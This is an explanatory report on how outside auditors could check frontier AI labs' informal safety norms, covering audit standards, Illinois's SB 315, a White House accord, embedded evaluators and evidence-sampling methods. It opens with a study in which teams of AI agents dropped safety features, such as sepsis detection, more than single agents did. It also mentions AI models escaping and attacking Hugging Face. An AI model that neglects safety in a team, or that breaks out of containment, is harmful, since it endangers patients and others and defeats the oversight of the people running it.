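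The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, is a poor guide to what a team of its copies will do.

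The researchers then tried to close the gap. Giving the team a group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

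Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although results were uneven across models. A document from the project manager setting out the safety requirements helped modestly and inconsistently. Using both was the most reliable remedy. It brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and to within a few points of it on the news task for every model but one. A similar combination also worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

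Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety in the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The safety lead seems to have helped by changing those behaviours, whereas the document probably just made the programmers more cautious.

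This explanation is plausible but not certain. Another AI model identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement even though it had to quote evidence. The link was also much weaker in the news task. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

The results apply most directly to labs that hand work to teams of agents, as many now do. It is less clear how far they apply to people, but psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in humans since the 1960s, and it would be surprising if lab staff were immune to it. The instruction that made everyone responsible failed, as such instructions often do in offices, which is a good reason to name a particular person for each job in the objection norm.

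But the agents had easier working conditions than people do. They were all working on the same job, and none had a bonus that depended on the launch date or a boss who disliked bad news. When the safety lead changed a colleague's file, the colleague didn't complain to the chief executive. Agents may also stick to their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow instructions closely, whereas an engineer who stays silent may be afraid, and the title of safety lead won't remove that fear. A human safety lead needs the authority that the agents' lead had, and also protection from the people whose runs they stop.

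## How to set up an outside audit of safety norms

A lab can announce that its safety lead has the power to stop a run and needn't fear the people whose runs they stop. Outsiders have little reason to believe it, and some have concluded the opposite. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An independent audit could test a claim like this if the people involved settle a few things first.

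### What an audit needs before it starts

Auditors who examine something other than financial accounts, such as a factory's carbon emissions, often follow ISAE 3000, a standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013. Under this standard, an auditor who has no suitable benchmark, or can't expect to get the evidence, should normally turn the job down. An audit of the objection norm would need the following:

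| What the audit needs | At the invented lab |
|---|---|
| A subject to examine | How the lab handled objections to large runs in the past year |
| A responsible party, who answers for the subject | The company, through its head of research |
| Audit criteria, the benchmarks for judging it | The seven clauses |
| An independent auditor | A firm with no stake in the lab's success |
| Access to evidence | The objection log, the list of runs and private conversations with staff |
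| An assurance level, or how much confidence the conclusion should give | Reasonable or limited assurance |

ISAE 3000 defines both assurance levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the lab complied with the rule in all important respects. At the invented lab, this might mean comparing all 12 logged objections with the computing records and looking for any that were never logged. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing they saw suggests the lab broke the rule. Reading the log and questioning a few managers might be enough. Readers need to know which level of assurance the audit gave, because a newspaper could report either result as "lab passes safety audit".

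An audit needs a responsible party to give the auditor access and fix whatever is wrong. Nobody can do this for an unorganised industry, so an audit of "the industry's safety norms" couldn't begin.

### Whether the objection norm can serve as a benchmark

ISAE 3000 sets five tests for criteria. The informal objection norm fails most of them:

| Test | What it requires | Informal norm | Seven clauses |
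|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers make decisions | Passes | Pass |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change those decisions | Fails | Pass, with a gap |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach similar results | Fails | Mostly pass |
| Neutrality | The criteria don't slant the results | Fails | Mostly pass |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the results mean | Fails | Pass |

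The informal norm is relevant because anyone worried about escaped models would like to know whether the lab answers warnings, but it isn't reliable because staff never settled what counts as an answer. Two auditors could therefore reach different results without either making a mistake. One might count any reply and find that 9 of the 12 objections were answered in time, while the other might count only replies that satisfied the objector and find 6. Under clause 4, both auditors would disregard replies from the training team and could look up the official ruling on any reply that the objector disputed, though they might still disagree about one or two.

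An auditor will struggle to stay neutral about an informal norm because somebody has to tell them what it is. A head of research will probably describe a version that the lab has followed, and nobody has the authority to correct them. The lab may also have written the seven clauses to suit itself, but it wrote them before anyone knew the results, and critics can read the text.

The written version still doesn't cover objections that arrive during a run, so leads could ignore all of them and get a clean report. The auditor should tell readers this, since they might otherwise assume that the lab answers all objections. Readers must also be able to obtain the criteria, so the lab couldn't keep the clauses confidential and publish only the verdict.

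The standard-setters also exclude vague descriptions of expectations, and an informal norm usually reaches an auditor in exactly that form.

An auditor can still examine an informal norm, but can't use it as the benchmark. The lab could claim in writing that somebody replied to 9 of last year's 12 logged objections before the run started, and an auditor could check that claim. The auditor could also borrow a benchmark, such as the EU Code's indicator that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. But the auditor couldn't determine in either case whether the three early runs were breaches until somebody with authority said what the norm required.

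### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of AI developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

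The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known by its bill number, SB 315, sets these terms:

- **Independence:** neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Access:** the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", without redactions. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
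- **Report:** the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements, assesses internal controls in detail, and describes the method and any conflicts of interest.
- **Publication:** within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.
- **Penalties:** a developer that skips the audit, or breaks its own safety framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

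Unwritten practice mostly falls outside the audit. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so an auditor has no duty to check a norm that the developer hasn't documented. The right of access also mentions only materials, so a developer might argue that it doesn't have to make staff available for interviews. The auditor could reply that the Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which questioning people is an ordinary way to gather evidence.

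The auditor can better examine informal norms through the assessment of internal controls, which must cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people who implement the rules. An organisation chart can show that a lab has designated a head of safety, but to find out whether the lab has empowered that person, the auditor would have to ask what happened the last time they told a training lead to wait.

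The annual audit has to cover only the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. A different section comes closest to the objection norm. It forbids retaliation and requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the company's response. A lab could leave every report unanswered and still pass the audit, unless its framework also promised replies.

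If the invented lab put clause 2 in its framework, the auditor would have to check it, so a cautious lawyer would have one more reason to leave it out.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company committed to four layers of checks:

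1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

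The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company sets up its in-house monitoring team, engages an outside auditor, and announces which technical safety controls it will introduce and when.
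- **By 31 January 2027:** each company puts minimum standards for those controls into effect, and tries to have its board committee meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX accepted these dates. The commitments remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, they set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the audit had not started.

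The companies also haven't agreed on a standard for auditors to measure them against. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, each auditor will probably judge its client's controls by what the client says they are for.

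An informal norm doesn't fit easily into this arrangement, because nobody deliberately designed it as a control. It can still explain why a control failed. After OpenAI's September breakout, for example, an auditor would want to know what reviewers thought they should do after acknowledging an alert, and whether anyone would have minded if they had stopped the run themselves.

The December announcement may encourage a narrower reading. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing models without examining how people at the company make decisions.

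### Federal efforts to override state law

The Illinois audits may never happen as currently planned. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. According to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*, the attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override many of them. The order also attached conditions to some federal broadband money to discourage states from enforcing laws that the administration considers onerous.

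A court ruling or an act of Congress could override SB 315, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. The order evidently didn't deter Illinois legislators, who passed the bill five months later. SB 315 is the only state law that requires an annual audit, so if it were overridden, the accord's voluntary version would matter much more for American developers.

SB 315 also lets a developer comply with federal rules instead, according to Latham & Watkins, if the state's emergency management agency has designated them as equivalent. Those rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reports, but the list of conditions doesn't mention audits of internal governance. A federal substitute might therefore leave out the assessment of whether senior safety staff have any power.

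### Reviewing a company against its own framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that developers voluntarily invite an outsider to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such compliance reviews. A separate adequacy review assesses whether the framework itself is any good. A lab that promises only to "take employee concerns seriously" could do well in a compliance review but badly in an adequacy review.

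The paper offers three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the field |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also wider evidence of daily operations, and technical systems |
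| Benchmark | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| If the company falls short | No delays | It delays some work until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some work until it complies in key areas |

The reviewer turns a framework into a list of controls by converting each promise into something they can check. For example, clause 2 might become the control "the scheduling system does not start a large run while an objection is open". The reviewer could then test this by posting a dummy objection and trying to start a large run.

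The minimalist version would tell outsiders very little about norms. A lab could pass with clause 2 in its framework and a head of safety on its organisation chart, even if every lead ignored objections. The middle version seems the minimum for an audit of norms because it is the first to include staff interviews. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they hadn't shared with senior managers, though they also warn that employees may censor themselves.

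Companies have some legitimate reasons to prefer a shallow review. Reviewers may see information that would help a thief steal a model, and their questions take up employees' time. Homewood and colleagues mention a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging which files reviewers open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. These precautions protect files well, but if the company also logged which employees the reviewers met, managers would know who had been talking.

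Even the comprehensive version starts from the framework, so it can miss norms the framework doesn't mention. For example, a reviewer could complete the whole list without discovering that everyone at the lab understands that launch dates don't move.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to begin with the company's risks. The auditors would check the company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but the paper's argument for a wide scope is convincing.

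The paper warns against abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part carefully and draws a conclusion about the whole. For instance, an auditor might test the invented lab's sandbox, find it sound and report that training runs are safe. But if nobody retests the sandbox after software updates, the result could be out of date within a week. Danger can also arise before a model is released, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The paper therefore includes a company's internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions in the audit.

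Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish:

| Level | What the auditor does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
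| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The two levels in ISAE 3000 describe how sure an auditor is about a given question, while moving up the AALs also broadens the question.

The paper recommends giving auditors access, including staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor might interview engineers to understand how a model works. The objection norm concerns how a company makes decisions, so it fits naturally only at AAL-2 and above. An AAL-2 audit might still not detect that managers had coached everyone who spoke to the auditor, because only AAL-4 rules out that sort of deception.

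Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as one of the slower-moving parts of a company, suited to an occasional thorough check. This is plausible for a settled company, but norms can collapse much faster. They also suggest that every finding state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, which helps with this problem. A finding that the lab keeps the objection norm could lapse if a new head of research took over, the staff grew by a third, or a run went ahead despite an open objection and nobody complained.

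They also want auditors to choose their own criteria and methods instead of confirming those the company picked. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the report describes managers who ignore objections, because outsiders can't exploit that.

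### The first evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have both named outside evaluators who will work inside the companies. Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access" in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements in November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said their work would support its commitments under the accord.

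OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but the agreements give less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees it can talk to and may withhold information for security or commercial reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

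Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction in Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. He still welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Most of the work also concerns models. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. A list of approved engineers may be only a minor inconvenience for that work.

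The same terms would severely weaken an audit of norms. A company would probably be reluctant to list a researcher whose objections keep getting ignored, and employees will be careful about what they say if the company must be told beforehand that they are speaking. The attestation rule would also let a company block the most important finding, since a norm consists largely of what people believe about one another, and there may be no document that proves it.

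Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but colleagues who believe it may avoid the evaluators whether or not it is true. A contract for a norms audit should therefore let the auditor choose whom to interview, meet them without a manager present, and publish anonymised findings without the company's approval.

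### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. SB 315 only partly prevents this. It stops a developer from making the fee depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic makes the conflict worse. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, several evaluators objected to arrangements like this, where whoever examines a lab from the inside also earns substantial money from it in other ways. Anthropic's own conditions rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluators might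 still hesitate to embarrass an important partner. It isn't clear whether Accenture could do the Illinois audit, because the Act's definitions don't cover "financial interest".

Non-profit evaluators that use their own money avoid this problem, and Anthropic has discussed pilots funded this way. But donations may not pay for annual audits of every large developer, and donors can also have their own views about AI.

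Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing a lab and working for one. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under these measures the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

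Developers could pay into a common fund, from which an independent body hires an auditor for each of them. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and it could extend that charge to cover audits. A common fund would be particularly useful in such a small market, because an auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, paying similar fees, would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left.

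### Who is competent, and who checks the auditors

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Accounting firms know how to run an audit but may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. Homewood and colleagues sensibly suggest pairing the two. An audit of norms would also need someone who knows how to study organisations, because accountants and machine-learning researchers don't normally learn how to find out whether employees fear their managers.

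The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited the evaluators' resources are. Mother Jones reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, but an auditor with a commercial reputation to protect might not, so somebody should also check the auditors' work.

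Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are considering an industry organisation to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Without such supervision, an AI version would leave the labs in charge of the people who check them.

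The government could also do the audit itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. They may be right about testing models, because the techniques change every few months. Interviewing staff and comparing a log with a list of runs are more familiar tasks, and government inspectors of nuclear plants and aircraft already do similar work.

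Whoever supervises the auditors should reopen some of their files each year. For example, if an auditor had cleared a lab's objection norm after speaking to ten people the head of research had picked, the supervisor could order a new audit with a different list of interviewees.

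## How auditors gather and weigh evidence about unwritten practice

An auditor who speaks only to people the head of research picked will mostly hear what the head of research wants outsiders to hear. To check those conversations, the auditor needs other kinds of evidence, which are good for different questions:

| Evidence | Example at the invented lab | Good for finding out | Poor for finding out |
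|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The seven clauses, training slides | What the lab asks of people | Whether anyone does it |
| Decision records | The objection log, start times, chat messages | What happened, and when | Why people did it, and which worries they never wrote down |
| Interviews | An hour alone with a training lead | People's reasons, and how colleagues reacted to a breach | Anything the person is afraid or embarrassed to mention |
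| Anonymous surveys | A questionnaire for all 120 research staff | How common an opinion is | What lies behind the answers |
| Observation | Sitting in on launch meetings | How people treat an objector | Rare events, and how people behave unwatched |

### Judging culture from published text

Outsiders often have only documents to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

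One criterion is whether the company has a "strong risk culture". The raters looked for it in the framework, so a company could score points only by writing about its culture. If the leads at one lab always wait for an answer to an objection but its framework doesn't mention this, the lab would get no credit for it. A rival whose leads ignore objections could raise its score by adding a paragraph about risk training.

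Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. This matters less for some of the other criteria, such as involving internal auditors, on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero, and having a dedicated executive risk officer, for which the median score was zero. If a company promises to appoint a risk officer, a journalist can ask for the person's name, but a claim to have a strong culture is harder to check. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what companies have promised than to what it is like to work there.

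Auditors with access to internal documents can learn more, especially by comparing versions. If the first plan for a launch set aside three days for retesting the sandbox and the final plan set aside none, the auditor can ask who cut that time and whether anyone objected.

### How many records to read

Suppose the lab requires a second engineer to approve every change to its sandbox software, and its engineers make 10,000 changes a year. The auditor can't check them all, but could pick 59 at random. If all 59 had a second engineer's approval, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the year's changes lacked that approval.

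To see why, suppose that exactly 5% of changes lacked approval. Each change the auditor picked would then have a 0.95 chance of being fine, and the chance that all 59 were fine would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

A lab that broke the rule that often, or more often, would therefore pass this test less than one time in 20.

Even with this result, the breach rate could be just under 5%, which would mean almost 500 unapproved changes a year. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 cases without a breach. The test also fails if the auditor finds a single breach. To allow for one breach and still conclude that the rate is below 5%, the auditor has to check 93 cases and choose that number beforehand. Otherwise they could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

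The auditor also has to be able to recognise a breach. An engineer who approves 400 lines of code without reading them leaves the same approval record as one who spent an hour reading them. The time of the approval may help, since nobody can read 400 lines in 20 seconds, but an engineer who waits a few hours before approving unread code will still appear to have reviewed it.

The lab logged only 12 objections last year, so the auditor should read them all. Three had no answer before the run started. Because the count covers every logged objection, it has no sampling error, and clause 2 doesn't allow for occasional breaches. The auditor should report all three, say what each was about, and not give the lab a clean result at either assurance level.

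The lab's usual behavior is harder to determine. If the 12 cases are a sample of that behavior, the 95% confidence interval for the share of objections the lab answers in time is roughly 43% to 95%. A lab whose true rate was at the lower limit would have only a 1 in 40 chance of answering nine or more of 12 objections in time, and one at the upper limit would have the same chance of answering nine or fewer.

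Even if leads had waited all 12 times, the breach rate could still be as high as 22%. At 12 objections a year, the lab would need almost five years without a breach to match the evidence from the 59 code changes. If the lab answered 11 out of 12 objections next year, the auditor still couldn't report an improvement. There would then be four failures in 24 objections over two years, and if they fell at random, there would be about a 30% chance that no more than one came in the second year.

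These calculations assume that the cases are independent, and they may not be. All three early runs might belong to the same lead in the same launch month, and then the 75% average would not describe anyone at the lab. This is another reason to read the cases as well as count them.

### Objections that never reached the log

The auditor can also estimate how many objections people made but didn't log. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

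Suppose the log contains 12 objections from last year. The auditor asks staff which objections they remember, without showing them the log, and they describe eight. Six of the eight are in the log, which suggests that it contains about three-quarters of all objections. The total would then be around 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16, so about four are missing from the log, including the two that staff described. The real total is probably higher, because people who were too nervous to log an objection may also be too nervous to mention it to an auditor.

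Auditors can also look at chat messages, but there may be millions of them, so auditors will want AI agents to do the reading. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who relied on agents in the Hugging Face investigation, said the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor could test the agents in the same way as the code approvals, by reading 59 randomly chosen conversations in which the agents found no objection. If the auditor finds none either, the agents probably missed objections in fewer than 5% of the conversations they dismissed.

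### Interviews, surveys and observation

In interviews, questions about a particular run work best, because the auditor can check the answers against the log. Auditors also learn more from surprising answers. Suppose that 95 out of 100 heads of research would say "our leads always wait" if it were true, and 80 out of 100 would say so if it were false. Hearing this should barely change an auditor's mind. An admission that leads often don't wait deserves more weight, because on these figures it is four times as likely at a lab where it is true (20 out of 100) as at one where it isn't (5 out of 100).

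Anonymous surveys reach more people, but they only record the views of those who reply. Suppose 60 of the 120 research staff return a questionnaire, and 45 of them say they would be comfortable raising an objection. The share of all research staff who are comfortable could be anywhere from 38%, if everyone who didn't reply is uncomfortable, to 88%, if they are all comfortable. The lab will want to announce 75% for its whole staff, though that is only the share among those who replied. People who distrust their managers may be the least likely to reply, but so may people busy with a launch. The auditor should publish the response rate next to the result and try to interview some of those who didn't reply.

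Observation doesn't rely on people to describe their own behaviour. In a launch meeting, an auditor can see whether the chair asks for objections, whether anyone looks surprised by the question, and what happens to the first person who answers it. But managers will behave better than usual while an auditor is watching. The auditor might also see nothing relevant, because with 12 objections a year, the chance of seeing one in any given fortnight is only about 37%. Observation therefore suits routine conduct, such as how reviewers respond to alerts, better than it suits the objection norm.

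### When the evidence conflicts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends teams to assess safety culture at nuclear plants, uses documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. Its guidance is that assessors should analyse the results of each method separately before looking for themes common to all of them. This is sensible because somebody who has just read a glowing survey may discount the one engineer who complains in an interview. Assessors should also describe the culture they found before comparing it with the IAEA's picture of a good one, so that they don't just look for the features they hope to see. However, the teams come by invitation, so the plant knows when to expect them.

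Suppose the auditor at the invented lab follows this approach and gets four results that seem inconsistent. The head of research says that leads always wait. The log contains three runs where the lead didn't wait. In interviews, most leads say they would never ignore "a serious objection". In the survey, staff who have been at the lab for more than two years are comfortable objecting, but newer staff aren't.

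ISAE 3000, the auditing standard, requires an auditor to do more work when two sources disagree, so the auditor should go back to the three early runs rather than average these results or go with the majority. The auditor finds that all three objections came from people in their first year. The leads were truthful about how they handle objections they think are serious, but they don't take newcomers' objections seriously. The four sources together establish, as none would alone, that the informal norm is narrower than the written rule in Clause 1, which gives every employee and contractor the right to object.

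Auditors can't always resolve conflicting accounts. If a lead says they answered an objection by phone and the objector denies it, the auditor may never find out who is right and should report both accounts. Records are generally better evidence than memory for when something happened, while interviews are better for why. It also helps to trace each piece of evidence to its source, because several pieces may share one. A policy document, a slide presentation and a statement by the head of research may all repeat what one office wrote, and three colleagues who "heard that she got into trouble" may all have heard it from the same person.

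### Whether culture surveys track safety at nuclear plants

Auditors would have more reason to trust culture surveys if plants with better scores also turned out to be safer. A review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found more evidence of a link between culture and safety in chemical plants than in nuclear ones. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) then tested the link across almost the whole American nuclear industry.

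In the summer of 2010, researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each of 63 sites, 97% of the country's operating sites, to complete an online survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The survey started with 110 statements, which the researchers cut to 60, and people rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared each site's average score with its safety record in 2010 and 2011.

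They expressed the results as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. These are 7 of the 11 measures, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant:

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings with causes related to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
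| Safety allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The correlation of −0.37 between survey scores and shutdowns in 2010 means that the two shared about 14% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The scores are clearly related to safety, but an auditor who knew only a site's score would often misjudge its record.

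Two of the survey's themes are particularly relevant to norms. Workers agreed most strongly with statements about their own duties, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", with an average of 6.54 out of 7 for the theme. Scores on this theme were unrelated to most of the safety measures, perhaps because almost everyone agreed. Statements about management's commitment, such as "people are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues", averaged only 5.07. Sites that scored higher on this second theme tended to have fewer inspection findings in 2010, with a correlation of −0.44. An AI lab's survey should therefore cover what happens to people who object, as well as whether people ought to object.

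The study doesn't show that a better culture made plants safer. Problems at a plant in spring 2010 may have lowered its staff's mood by the summer. The 2011 figures reduce that problem, but a good owner could explain both the high scores and the good record. Some of the measures also depend on the judgement of inspectors, who may form an impression of a plant's culture before they classify what went wrong. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that the researchers had to use smaller problems instead. A study of AI labs would have the same difficulty with escaped models, and it would have far fewer than 63 labs to compare.

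Morrow and colleagues also describe earlier research in other industries, where the results were more mixed. When researchers pooled past studies, culture scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with how safely employees said they behaved, but only at −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries. One likely reason for the difference is that the same people rated the culture and their own behaviour, so a cheerful employee would give high marks to both. In one five-year study, culture scores didn't predict the next year's accidents.

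### What assessors found at Boeing and missed at Davis-Besse

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The 24 experts on the review came from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, reviewed seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and visited six Boeing sites. Their February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

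Boeing had plenty of written material on safety, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Many employees couldn't explain what the company's safety management system was for. The panel also looked at the Boeing engineers who approve designs on behalf of the federal regulator. The company had reorganised their management to protect them from pressure, but managers could still punish them through pay and through the rankings that decide who gets laid off, a risk the organisation chart would not have shown.

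The review was thorough, but it took about a year. It covered only Boeing, so it can't show whether the disconnect was worse there than at other manufacturers. The report also came out too late to test whether its findings could predict an accident, because a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight a few weeks earlier, in January 2024.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the assessors did miss the problem. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a thin stainless steel lining was still holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should have caught the corrosion. NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and rust but hadn't recognised their importance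 or fully passed the information on. The NRC also considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

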